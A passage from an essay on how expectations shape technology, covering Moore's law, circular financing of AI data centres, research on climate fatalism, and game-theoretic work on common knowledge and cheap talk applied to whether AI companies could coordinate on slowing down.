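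One of his examples was the worldwide race for high-definition television. In the 1980s Japan promoted an analogue system, and Europe rushed to develop its own so that it wouldn't depend on Japan's. American digital designs then made both obsolete. The people who had called high-definition television the future were right, but much of the money had gone into analogue systems.

In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist MacKenzie (1996) applied Merton's idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy to technology. He wrote that winning technologies may be "best because they have triumphed, rather than triumphing because they are best". If people believe that a technology will succeed, inventors work on it, investors fund it and customers buy it. This support improves the technology while its rivals stagnate, and its success then seems to prove that the belief was right.

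A review in Books and Culture describes one of his cases, the laser gyroscope, which replaced mechanical gyroscopes in aircraft navigation largely through a self-fulfilling prophecy. But aircraft would have had gyroscopes of some kind anyway, so belief affected which of the two kinds they used. If AI is similar, expectations may affect which kind of AI people build more than whether they build it at all.

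### How Moore's law came true

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on the most advanced chips doubles at regular intervals. Because the doubling was so steady, people often treat it as something close to a law of nature, and MacKenzie and Wajcman give it as the most famous example of this way of thinking. MacKenzie thinks that it became self-fulfilling, because companies used it to decide what to develop and where to invest. It happened in stages:

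1. In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild, noticed that the number of components had been doubling about every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years.
2. Companies began to plan around the trend. Chips and computers take years to design, so a company that planned for slower progress than its competitors risked launching a product that was already out of date.
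3. In the 1990s the American chip industry, later joined by others, turned the trend into a published roadmap. This gave the size of the components in each coming generation of chips, the year it was due and the problems that engineers had to solve by then. Red cells in its tables marked requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet.
4. Suppliers worked to those dates. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals and testing machines at about the same time. A supplier that was two years early would have had no customers, and one that was two years late would have lost them. Each therefore did best to be ready when it expected the others to be ready.
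5. The chips came out more or less on schedule, so everyone had more reason to trust the next set of dates.

By the fourth stage, the suppliers were in a game much like a stag hunt, except that they were coordinating on a date rather than on restraint.

Expectations could not have sustained Moore's law unless physics allowed it. For decades, making transistors smaller also made them faster, cheaper and more power-efficient. If they had stopped working at ten times their present size, no roadmap could have kept the trend going. In the mid-2000s, chipmakers had to abandon plans for much faster processors because the chips would have run too hot. The trend was also several years old when Moore noticed it, so belief in Moore's law can't have started it.

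But physics doesn't explain the timing. In the mid-1990s the roadmap allowed three years between generations. The leading manufacturers then began to introduce a new generation about every two years, because none of them wanted to be late. The physics hadn't changed, but the companies now expected each other to move faster. So expectations can set the pace of a technology, within the limits of what is possible and what people will pay for.

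This is mixed news for anyone who hopes that AI developers could agree on a slower schedule. The chip industry did coordinate on shared dates, in public, with dozens of companies involved. But it abandoned the slower schedule once the leaders saw an advantage in beating it. (The roadmap was never meant to hold anyone back, and nobody paid a penalty for being early.)

Other trends have stopped even though physics would have allowed them to continue. The Technium, a site by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, describes a curve of rising speeds that pointed to a Moon landing decades before the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke expected one. Kelly asks whether the curve was a self-fulfilling prophecy or revealed a deeper trend. A deeper trend is less likely given that the American government then cut the funding and nobody landed on the Moon in the half-century after 1972. Supersonic airliners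 also worked, but they burned so much fuel and made so much noise that Concorde flew only a few routes and retired in 2003. Moon landings and supersonic flights could continue only while someone paid for them, and the same is true of AI development.

### Paying for AI with expected demand

AI companies need data centres long before they have the customers to pay for them, so they raise money based on the demand they expect. Suppose a cloud company builds a data centre for $10 billion. The equipment lasts five years and costs $0.5 billion a year to run, so the company has to earn $2.5 billion a year to break even, ignoring interest. An AI developer rents all of it at that price. Each year, the developer gets $1.5 billion of the rent from its own customers and the other $1 billion from investors, including the company that sold the chips for the data centre.

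Part of the chipmaker's revenue is now its own money coming back, which is called circular financing. The businesses still look healthy because the data centre is full, the chipmaker's sales are up, and the cloud company can use the rental contract to borrow money for another data centre. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a plan of this kind in September 2025, saying it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems.

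Circular financing needn't be dishonest or foolish. The extra billion might pay for a better model, which might attract enough customers to cover the whole rent. In that case, the investors' belief will have helped make itself true. If the investors lose patience first, the developer can pay only $1.5 billion, and the data centre loses $1 billion a year even though the technology works as well as before. As with Merton's bank, the result depends on expectations only in a middle range, where the developer has too few paying customers to do without the investors' patience but enough for that patience to save it.

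Circular financing also makes one company's financial trouble more likely to spread to the others. If the developer in the example stopped paying its full rent, the cloud company might struggle to repay its lenders and would probably cancel its next order of chips. The chipmaker would then lose sales just as its stake in the developer lost value.

When companies borrow heavily to build data centres, the borrowing shows what lenders expect, and lenders form their expectations partly by watching other lenders. If each takes the others' investments as evidence of future demand, a hundred investments may contain little more information than the first few. A politician who sees all the building may well conclude that nothing can stop AI. The spending does create some momentum, since a company that has already bought chips has every reason to use them, but it has less bearing on whether anyone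 will pay for the next set.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain why investors might stay patient for so long. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but what he calls deep hype rests on a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, so nobody can show that the promise has failed. A vague promise is also easier to revise. A company can change what it means by AGI, while one that promises a new kind of insulin has to produce insulin that works. He adds that venture capitalists are used to funding companies with no immediate profits, and that they invest quickly for fear of missing out.

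His paper is theoretical and based on what AGI's promoters say, so it can't show how much their words influenced investors. His doubts about whether AGI is technically feasible have become less convincing as models have improved. But distant promises are still hard to check. A better model this year is good evidence that the technology works, but weaker evidence that the company selling it will earn enough in 2032 to repay its debts.

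### More like chips or more like a boom?

In the late 1990s, internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but many people in the telecommunications industry believed it was doubling every 100 days. Partly because of this belief, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Over three years, traffic would grow eightfold at the actual rate and 2,000-fold at the rate they believed. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent their customers the money to buy from them, and when the lending stopped, many of those customers went bankrupt. Later internet companies used the cable.

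On the technical side, AI looks similar to Moore's law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models make smaller errors in predicting text as developers train them with more computing power, and that the improvement follows a smooth curve. By their formula, ten times as much computing power reduces the error by about 11%. This relationship doesn't depend on anyone believing in it. Developers can also test each new model within months, as chipmakers could test each new generation of chips.

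AI's costs are much less like those of Moore's law. By an industry rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubled every four years, or rose about 2.4-fold in five. But each new generation of chips made components cheaper, so sales of one generation helped pay for the next. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive AI models had been growing 2.4-fold every year. At that rate, if a model costs $1 billion to train today, its successor would cost about $80 billion in five years and more than $6 trillion in ten. Spending can't keep growing like that for as long as Moore's law lasted. Better chips and methods can keep models improving after spending slows, but probably not at the same pace.

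AI therefore seems to combine a technical trend that resembles Moore's law with financing that resembles the fibre boom. The financing could collapse while the technology kept working. Lenders might ask for higher interest, customers might spend less than expected, or delays in connecting data centres to the grid might leave expensive chips idle while debts came due. Developers would then have to train smaller models or wait longer between large ones. They would still have their existing chips, models and methods, and the surviving companies would buy bankrupt companies' data centres cheaply.

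The current pace of AI development depends on the investment boom, and therefore on what investors expect. But a crash would probably delay advanced AI rather than prevent it, so the claim that it will arrive doesn't depend on the boom lasting. A crash would also be a poor substitute for a planned slowdown, because developers short of money might cut safety research before training runs, and they would have no more reason to trust each other when funding returned.

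## What does research on climate fatalism show about calling an outcome unstoppable?

Investors and suppliers who expect a technology to succeed help to build it. People with no money in it can also help it succeed, by giving up on stopping it. Fatalism is the belief that nothing people do can change an outcome, and some of the best evidence on its effects comes from research on climate change.

Climate fatalists are a minority. Ipsos polled 20,000 people in 27 countries for *Climate fatalism grips young people worldwide* and found that a fifth of those under 35 thought it was too late to fix climate change. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* (2026) classifies 11% of people aged 50 and over in England as "risk-aware but fatalistic".

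### Does fatalism reduce action?

In 2019 Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith analysed two international surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as a danger were more likely to have changed their behaviour because of it and to be willing to pay to address it. Those who thought it was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour or to be willing to pay, and their fatalism seemed to weaken the effect of worry.

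This could mean that fatalism discourages people from acting. But someone who doesn't want to give up their car may find it comforting to think that giving it up would be useless. Biggs suspected the same of the beliefs behind racial discrimination. Something else, such as distrust of the government, might also make people both fatalistic and inactive. A survey that questions people only once can't tell these explanations apart.

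In *Individualist–Collectivist Differences in Climate Change Inaction* (2019), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues first surveyed 182 students at Nanjing University. Students who thought their own actions could do little about climate change had acted less often over the previous six months (a correlation of 0.48). Belief in climate change and worry about its risks explained 12% of the differences in how often students acted, and adding this sense of futility raised the figure to 25%.

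The psychologists then randomly assigned 181 people to read either that climate change was intractable or neutral information. The first group ended up more convinced of its intractability and less inclined to adopt a low-carbon lifestyle. So the belief can make people intend to do less, though the experiment was small and didn't track what they later did. Xiang and colleagues used "intractable" to mean that individual action can't solve the problem, which is closer to the claim of futility than to the claim of arrival.

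### Fear and effort

A much larger experiment measured effort as well as opinions. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Some participants wrote a letter for a child to read in 2055. Others learned that 99% of climate scientists agree that humans are the main cause of global warming. One group read alarming facts in a "doom and gloom" style, and a control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

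The researchers then measured four outcomes:

- belief that climate change is real and serious
- support for policies such as carbon taxes
- willingness to share a fact about meat and emissions on social media
- effort on a dull task, in which participants searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit

For each page that a participant completed, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree.

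The gloomy message increased sharing by 12.1%, more than any other message. But it reduced tree planting, and among people who doubted climate change it reduced support for climate policy. None of the 11 approaches led people to plant more trees than the control group did.

One likely reason is that the approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have had less patience left for the numbers. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the other approaches seemed to increase tree planting, though some of the negative effects remained. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, that planting a few trees may seem pointless after reading about a catastrophe. The approaches also had more room to reduce tree planting than to increase it, because 53% of the control group completed all eight pages.

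Other experiments don't settle the matter. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (2025) used the same messages but measured people's motivation to exert effort. Presenting climate change as local and immediate, which had reduced tree planting, increased that motivation. This fits the idea that people planted fewer trees because they had run out of time. But *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity* (2024) reports that people who read a gloomy text were slightly less willing to do a similar task than people who read neutral information. Both groups read a text, so lost time is a less likely explanation for that result.

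None of these gloomy messages is quite a test of fatalism, because a message can be frightening without calling disaster unavoidable. Vlasceanu and colleagues also tested something close to the opposite of fatalism by telling one group that there was still time to act and describing past successes, such as saving the ozone layer. This increased support for climate policy among people who already took climate change fairly seriously. It didn't lead people to plant more trees, so hopeful messages may increase people's agreement more easily than their effort.

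### Surrender and other reasons to wait

People can accept that climate change is real and still argue for doing little about it. Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of climate delay*, identified 12 such arguments and sorted them into four groups: redirecting responsibility to someone else, promoting solutions that change little, emphasising the downsides of acting, and surrendering. The surrender group contains two arguments, that society is incapable of the large transformation needed ("change is impossible") and that it is already too late ("doomism").

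Talk of AI's inevitability sounds like surrender, but much of it belongs with the arguments about responsibility.

| Claim about AI | Closest climate argument | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will build it sooner or later | It is too late to stop climate change | Surrender |
| Rivals will go as fast as they can whatever we do | Other countries will take advantage if we cut emissions | Redirect responsibility |
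| Our restraint would change nothing that matters | Our emissions are too small to make a difference | Redirect responsibility |

The second row is what Lamb and colleagues call the "free rider" excuse. They quote the president of the Australian Young Liberals, who said that if Australia stopped emitting, other countries "would simply increase their emissions". This goes further than claiming that rivals won't respond, because he predicted that they would emit more. For the third row, Lamb (2020), in *How ‘discourses of delay’ are used to slow climate action*, quotes members of the German parliament from the far-right AfD, who calculated that Germany's planned cuts would lower the world's temperature by at most 0.000653°C.

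These arguments need different answers. Someone who has surrendered might change their mind after seeing that a solution works. Someone who expects rivals to take advantage already believes that restraint is possible, and would need some assurance that they won't.

Outright surrender seems to be rare in public debate. Researchers classified the arguments for delay in Irish parliamentary debates and media coverage of a 2021 climate bill, and found that only 2% expressed surrender, compared with 13% that redirected responsibility and 44% that emphasised the downsides.

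People's opinions also don't divide neatly into the four groups. German psychologists gave a questionnaire based on the 12 arguments to 966 people chosen to resemble the country's population. People who accepted one argument tended to accept most of the others, including both forms of surrender and the free rider excuse. The psychologists think nine of the 12 express a general wish to defend the way things are. Agreement with those nine accounted for about a third of the differences in support for climate policy, but only 1% to 7% of the differences in diet, activism and efforts to persuade friends.

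If people reason about AI in the same way, disproving one claim may not change many minds. Someone shown that rivals would slow down might switch to saying that a slowdown would cost too much. That person may still be sincere. *Discourses of climate inaction undermine public support* describes workshops held across the UK in 2020 and 2021, where participants liked many low-carbon ways of living in principle but doubted that a fair low-carbon future was possible. Lamb and colleagues accept that people may use these arguments sincerely and that the arguments often contain some truth. Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, add that interest groups can take advantage of such discussions, so someone can repeat another person's sincere argument as a tactic.

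Warning people about fatalistic messages can help them recognise these messages. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom* (2026), O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden tested this on 521 people using a simulated social media site. People who had received the warning were better at identifying posts that exaggerated climate doom, and saw them as considerably more manipulative (by 0.68 standard deviations). A fair warning about AI would be harder to write, because some forecasts that AI will arrive may be correct, and teaching people to distrust all of them would mislead them too.

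### What people think others will do

Much of the fatalism about climate change concerns what other people will do. In a study published in 2024, the economist Peter Andre and three colleagues used a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Respondents said whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and estimated how many of their compatriots would. Worldwide, 69% said they would, but the average guess was only 43%, and people in every country underestimated their compatriots' willingness to give.

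Gregg Sparkman, Nathaniel Geiger and Elke Weber found an even wider gap in the United States in 2022. Major climate measures such as a carbon tax had the support of 66% to 80% of Americans, depending on the policy, but Americans guessed that only 37% to 43% supported them.

A mistake like this can keep itself going. Suppose many people would contribute if at least half of the others did. If they think the figure is 43% when it is really 69%, they hold back, and the low level of contributions seems to confirm their guess. Andre and colleagues found that people who expected more of others were more willing to contribute, although this may partly be because people assume that others are like them.

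The true gap may also be smaller than it looks, because people who told an interviewer they would give up 1% of their income didn't have to do it. If some of them wouldn't actually pay, the pessimists may have judged their neighbours' behaviour more accurately than the survey answers suggest.

Correcting the mistake has had mixed results. In an earlier experiment with 8,000 Americans, the same four economists found that people underestimated how many others were trying to fight global warming and how many thought everyone should try. Learning the real figures made people willing to give more to a climate charity and support climate policies more. The effect was strongest among climate change sceptics, who had perhaps been furthest from taking action.

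Vlasceanu and colleagues also asked people to guess what share of people in their country considered climate change a global emergency, then told them the real figure, which was 65% in the United States. Correcting their guesses had no effect on beliefs, policy support or sharing, and it reduced tree planting, though not when the researchers adjusted for time.

One possible reason for the difference is that the second group learned only what others believed. Knowing that your neighbours are worried doesn't tell you whether they will do anything. The same applies to AI companies. Their leaders have talked about the dangers for years, so a rival who hears it again learns little about whether they would slow down. (People in both experiments also received the information privately, which doesn't make it common knowledge.)

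### Coming to like what seems certain

People who think something is bound to happen may also start to approve of it. Shortly before the 2000 American presidential election, the psychologists Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave people different forecasts of whether George W. Bush or Al Gore would win. Partisans rated a candidate as more desirable when he seemed more likely to win, even if he was from the other party. They also rated their own candidate as less desirable when he seemed likely to lose.

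The effect may depend on complete certainty. In 2012 Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told people about plans to lower speed limits in cities. Those who read that the change would definitely happen viewed it more favourably than a control group did, while those who read that there was a small chance it wouldn't happen viewed it less favourably, as if they were resisting while they still could. This might help explain why the word "inevitable" appeals to people promoting a technology, since "very likely" could have the opposite effect.

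Laurin also studied real events, and reported in 2018 that people in San Francisco became more favourable to a ban on plastic water bottles once it took effect, even though they already knew it was coming. Canadians did the same with new smoking restrictions, and Americans viewed Donald Trump more positively just after his inauguration than just before it. Knowing that something is coming apparently changes attitudes less than living with it does. On that evidence, people may object to advanced AI while it is still a forecast and accept it after it arrives, when objecting would be less useful.

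So far, years of hearing that AI is unstoppable haven't made Americans happy with its pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. But someone can think AI is moving too fast and also that nobody can slow it down, so a question about pace can't detect that kind of fatalism.

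### From millions of people to a few companies

Climate change and AI differ most in how much one participant can do. Xiang and colleagues report that living without a car saves about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and that the world emitted 36.8 billion tonnes in 2017. One person who gives up driving therefore cuts the total by about one part in 15 billion. If only four companies could build an advanced AI system, each would have far more influence over the outcome.

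However, each tonne of avoided emissions reduces warming very slightly, whatever everyone else does. Someone who gives up their car while their neighbours keep driving has still achieved a little, like the bandit in Glover's example who leaves a few beans on the plate. An AI company that holds back while a rival keeps going may achieve almost nothing if all that matters is who builds the system first.

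The findings apply best to voters, because there are millions of them, each has little influence, and they can easily misjudge what the others think. A voter who thinks that nobody can slow AI down has little reason to support a politician who promises to try. A pollster could test for the same mistake that Sparkman and colleagues found by asking Americans how many others think AI is developing too fast. If people guessed too low, publishing the real figure might make both voters and politicians bolder, though the climate experiments suggest that the direct effect on voters would be modest.

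Employees of AI companies, like voters, may not know how many of their peers share their doubts, and an anonymous staff survey could measure this. But a researcher who resigns or refuses a project gives up much more than someone who answers a questionnaire or searches a page of numbers for an hour, so the experiments can't show that better information would outweigh a large salary. Knowing what colleagues would do may matter more to employees than knowing what those colleagues think, since refusing together is safer than refusing alone.

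AI executives are a poor match for the public studied in climate research. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, distinguish between people's confidence that they can do something and their belief that doing it will make a difference. Many people lack both when it comes to climate change. A chief executive knows how to delay a training run and doubts only that it would help. That doubt is about a few particular rivals, so a public poll cannot resolve it. Rivals also have reasons to mislead one another, whereas a member of the public gains nothing by lying to a pollster about carbon taxes.

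Executives who believe their rivals won't slow down may also be right, whereas climate fatalists seldom are. If a company's main rival really wouldn't slow down, telling its chief executive to be more hopeful would only make the company judge its position less accurately. The biologists who overestimated their chances of being scooped are a better comparison, because they were experts competing with a few rivals to be first.

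Rationalisation is the exception, because nothing in the research on it suggests that people with power are immune. In the election study, the committed partisans were the ones who adjusted their opinions. An executive who has spent years building something they consider inevitable has an obvious motive to think it will turn out well. But psychologists have mostly studied rationalisation in students and members of the public, who had no say in the outcome. Executives do have a say, so they might rationalise more, to justify their own choices, or less, because they feel some control over the outcome.

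Direct evidence about AI is thin. The nearest thing to a test is a survey experiment that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran in 2018, when AI was far less capable. About 2,000 Americans said how strongly they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work with China to avoid an arms race. Each first read a nationalist argument for staying ahead, a warning about the dangers of a race, an appeal to common humanity, or no argument. People who read the warning agreed more strongly with cooperating than with investing, while the other groups favoured the two about equally. This suggests that warning people about a race needn't make them want to join it. But the experiment didn't vary whether people thought a race was avoidable.

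A better experiment would give everyone the same facts about AI's benefits and dangers, then tell some people that experts consider a race unavoidable and others that experts consider it undecided. Researchers could then compare how many people in each group supported a slowdown, signed a petition or gave money to a campaign. They could also run the experiment with AI company employees, although few employers would be likely to welcome it. To study executives, they would probably have to use simulated negotiations, in which the players as well as the experimenter can change expectations.

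## Can public statements change what rivals expect of each other?

Learning in private that a rival is willing to hold back may not be enough to persuade a company to do the same. Suppose the heads of two AI companies, A and B, each hear from a mutual friend that the other company would slow down if it felt safe. A knows that B is willing, but doesn't know whether B has heard the same about A. If B hasn't, B may race out of fear, and A has to allow for that. A could write to B, but A would then want a reply confirming that the letter had arrived, and B would want to know that the reply had arrived too.

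A and B lack common knowledge of each other's willingness to hold back.

### Rubinstein's emails

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed how much the missing steps can matter. His example can be applied to the two developers from the earlier stag hunt, who each need to be two-thirds sure of the other's restraint before holding back. There is an even chance that A has a government contract that makes racing its best choice whatever B does, and only A knows whether it has one. If it doesn't, its computer automatically emails B to say so. B's computer confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until an email gets lost. Each email has a one in a hundred chance of being lost. Each developer sees how many emails its own computer sent and then chooses whether to race.

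1. If A has the contract, it races.
2. If B receives nothing, there is a 99% chance that A has the contract, so B races.
3. Suppose A has no contract and has sent one email but received no reply. Either its email got lost or B's reply did. The first is slightly more likely, because B could reply only if the email arrived, and in that case B races. A therefore sees slightly less than an even chance of restraint. It needs two-thirds, so it races.
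4. Suppose B has replied once and heard nothing more. Either its reply got lost, which leaves A in the position just described, or A's next email did. B also sees slightly less than an even chance of restraint, so it races.
5. The same reasoning applies however many emails get through.

Both developers race even after a hundred emails, when each knows that there is no contract and that the other knows it too. If A had proved at a press conference, in front of B, that there was no contract, both could have held back. The chain reaction happens only if the level of trust required for holding back is above about one half, much as in van Damme and Carlsson's theorem.

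Rubinstein himself found it hard to believe that someone whose screen showed 17 emails would still play safe. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) similarly argues that people never reach the theoretical ideal of common knowledge and instead rely on rules of thumb, such as telling each member of a small group and hearing back from them. Another way is to gather everyone and have them declare their willingness face to face.

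### Ceremonies and people who keep quiet

The political scientist Michael Chwe uses common knowledge to explain public rituals. Postrel's *From Weddings to Football the Value of Communal Activities* gives the example of a presidential inauguration. Viewers already know who the president is, but they also see that everyone else is watching. People are more willing to support an authority when they know that others do. Chwe similarly explains why French revolutionaries liked to hold festivals in circles, where people could see each other, and why companies pay so much to advertise during the Super Bowl. On this view, a joint announcement by AI companies could matter even if they learned nothing new about each other from it.

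A public statement could also reveal opinions that people had been hiding. The economist Timur Kuran studied people who publicly support something they privately dislike because dissent is risky until enough others join in. He used this to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who took part.

A made-up example, similar to one of Kuran's, shows why such changes are hard to predict. Ten employees of an AI company all think it should slow down. One will say so regardless. Two others will each speak up once two colleagues have, and the next six will do so once three, four, five, six, seven and eight colleagues have, respectively. The last will never speak. Only one person speaks, so the managers may conclude that the staff are happy. But if one of the employees who needed two colleagues becomes slightly braver and needs only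 one, that employee speaks too. The others then follow one by one until nine people have spoken, although nobody's opinion of the company has changed.

### The extra weight of public information

People also respond to public information more strongly than its accuracy alone justifies, because they know that others have seen it. Morris and Shin (2002) calculated the size of this effect in *Social Value of Public Information*.

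Suppose several developers each have to decide how long to test a new model. Each cares equally about testing for as long as the danger warrants and about staying close to what the others do. One developer's staff recommend 4 months, while a published report, which is just as reliable, recommends 10. On the evidence alone, the best choice would be 7. But the other developers have read the report too. This developer's best guess is that their staff recommend about 7 months, and that they will settle on about 9 after giving the report extra weight themselves. Halfway between 7 and 9 is 8, so it tests for 8 months. (If the report has precision α, the staff's advice has precision β and the developer puts weight r on matching the others, the report's share of the decision is α/(α + (1 − r)β). Here that is two-thirds instead of one half.)

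If the report is wrong, it misleads every developer in the same direction. This is why Morris and Shin found that better public information can harm people who have useful information of their own, though it always helps people who have none. By their formula, the harm arises only when private information is at least eight times as precise as public information, so publishing is usually worthwhile. But a famous executive's remark that nobody can stop AI gets the same extra weight as a careful report, because every developer knows that its rivals have heard it.

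### "They would say that anyway"

A public promise of restraint faces a more basic problem, which the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. In the two-developer example, a developer that plans to restrain gets 4 if its rival restrains and 0 if it races. A developer that plans to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and 2 if it races. Whatever a developer plans to do, it is better off if its rival restrains, so it will promise restraint in the hope of encouraging that. The rival therefore learns nothing about the developer's plans from the promise and shouldn't change its mind.

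This depends on the payoffs. If racing alone earned 2 instead of 3, a developer that planned to race wouldn't care what its rival did and would have no reason to lie. (Talk helps in Baliga and Sjöström's earlier model of two governments because some governments do better by admitting that they are hawks.)

Another economist, Joseph Farrell, thought the order of events mattered too. Aumann's argument is compelling if a developer decides to race and then chooses what to say. But if the developer speaks first and expects its rival to believe its promise of restraint, its best choice is to keep that promise, because restraint gives it 4 and racing gives it 3. A promise that people expect to work can therefore be self-fulfilling, just as a prediction of a race can.

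### Testing promises in the laboratory

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in coordination games*, had students play a stag hunt in which the safe choice paid the same whatever the partner did. Without messages, no pairs in the later rounds reached the better outcome. The share rose to 53% when one player could announce a plan, and to 90% when both could. But nobody could gain by lying in this game, so it didn't test Aumann's argument.

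In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) tested this by slightly changing the payoff for the safe choice. They had 160 people at the University of Manchester play either a game like the one above or a version in which a player who chose the safe option also gained if the partner took the risk. Players made much the same promises in both games. After both partners had promised to cooperate, players kept their word more than 96% of the time in the first game and less than half the time in the second. In the second game, messages also raised the share of pairs in which only one player cooperated from 27% to 47%, evidently because some people believed promises they shouldn't have.

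Those results suggest that Aumann was largely right, but Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found the opposite with students in Barcelona. One player in each pair marked their intended choice on a slip of paper, which the other player read before choosing. In three games to which Aumann's objection applied, the share of pairs reaching the better outcome rose from 16% to 86%. In one of these games, which required the same two-thirds level of trust as the developers' game, the share rose from 21% to 84%.

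Charness also had some senders make their choice before writing the message, as Farrell had suggested. The rate fell to 38% and varied widely across the six groups. Two cooperated almost all the time, while cooperation soon collapsed in two others. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those kept that promise.

The table shows how often pairs reached the better outcome.

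| Study and game | Messages | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, no reason to lie | One-way | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues, no reason to lie | Two-way | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, no reason to lie | Two-way | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, reason to lie | Two-way | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, reason to lie | One-way | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, reason to lie, sender has already chosen | One-way | 13% | 38% |
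| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | One-way | not tested | 2% |

Payoffs can't explain the gap between Manchester and Barcelona, because Charness repeated the experiment with the Manchester payoffs and got 84%. The students in Barcelona may have trusted a handwritten note more than a computer message, found one promise easier to interpret than two simultaneous ones, or expected more of each other. *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* (Hallers-Haalboom, De Jaegher and colleagues, 2025) also reports that talking helped in a stag hunt.

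So talk is often much more effective than Aumann's logic suggests, but AI companies are in a less favourable position than most of these students. A company usually orders its chips and plans its next model long before it makes a public statement, so it is more like the senders who had already chosen. There are also more than two AI companies. In an experiment by Weber and colleagues, one player read out a statement urging the others to coordinate, which worked in groups of two but not in groups of ten. And if AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma, a promise alone will probably have almost no effect.

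### Recovering after a group has failed

Most of these students were starting fresh, whereas AI companies have been competing for years. *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations* (Brandts, 2009) describes experiments that Brandts and David Cooper ran on groups that had already failed to coordinate. Four students played the employees of a firm. In each round, they chose how many hours to work hard, from 0 to 40, and the firm paid a bonus based on the lowest number chosen. For the first ten rounds the bonus was small, and most firms ended up with at least one employee choosing 0 hours.

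The experimenters then announced a higher bonus to some of the firms. In 38 of these, the lowest effort had been zero. Ten rounds later, everyone was working the full 40 hours in 15 of the 38, and the lowest effort was still zero in 11. Firms did better when more employees increased their hours a lot straight away. Where only one did, the lowest effort averaged about 16 hours by the end, compared with 30 where all four did.

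A large increase in the bonus worked no better than a small one. With the original bonus, working harder made sense only if an employee was at least 94% confident that each of the other three would do the same. The largest bonus lowered that threshold to 76%, which should have helped a lot if money had been the main influence. Brandts thinks the increase worked largely by drawing everyone's attention to the need for change at the same moment, so he recommends launching such a scheme very publicly.

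Some of the improvement lasted. The experimenters later cut the bonus at 19 firms, and the lowest effort within the firm stayed the same in 10 of them. The Texas students in Van Huyck's experiment had gone straight back to the lowest possible effort when the original payoffs returned, but they were in groups of 14 to 16. A slowdown meant to be temporary might therefore be more likely to last among four AI companies than among fifteen.

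In a second experiment, other students acted as managers, who could change the bonus and send employees any message. Firms recovered more often when managers could send messages, and more often still when employees could reply. Profits were about a third higher when managers asked for more effort, but managers chose their own messages, so better managers may simply have made this request more often. Raising the bonus tended to cost more than it earned. A manager is more like a government or an industry body than a rival company, so the finding suggests that an outsider can help by proposing a specific target and explaining why everyone would gain from meeting it.

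### How an outsider can start a race

Public messages can also make conflict worse. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) models a conflict in which an extremist sends a cheap-talk message that both sides hear. When each side wants to match the other, as in a stag hunt, a hawkish extremist can use the message to make both sides more aggressive. This "fear-spiral", as the working paper's abstract calls it, leaves both sides worse off.

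For example, suppose each of the two developers sees a 75% chance that the other will hold back, which is above the two-thirds it needs to hold back itself. A defence contractor that would profit from a race then declares that one has begun. Even if neither developer believes the contractor, each may suspect that the declaration has alarmed the other. If that suspicion lowers each developer's estimate to 60%, both will race, and the contractor will appear to have been right.

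Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* describes the case Baliga and Sjöström had in mind. In November 2008, terrorists attacked Mumbai at a time when Pakistan's president wanted better relations with India. The economists suspected that militants backed by Pakistan's intelligence service were deliberately inflaming the conflict, partly to take pressure off themselves. A terrorist attack is more than words, so the case is better evidence that provocateurs exist than that words alone are enough to inflame a conflict. But some companies, such as Palantir and Scale AI, have profited from talk of an AI race.

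In the model, a dovish outsider has no matching power to calm the two sides in a game like a stag hunt. A dove's message can change behaviour only in conflicts where aggression by one side makes the other back down, and even then it makes one side more dovish and the other more hawkish. If the model is right, reassurance has to come from the rivals themselves or from someone who can change their payoffs.

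### The statements of 2023 and 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of three competing developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

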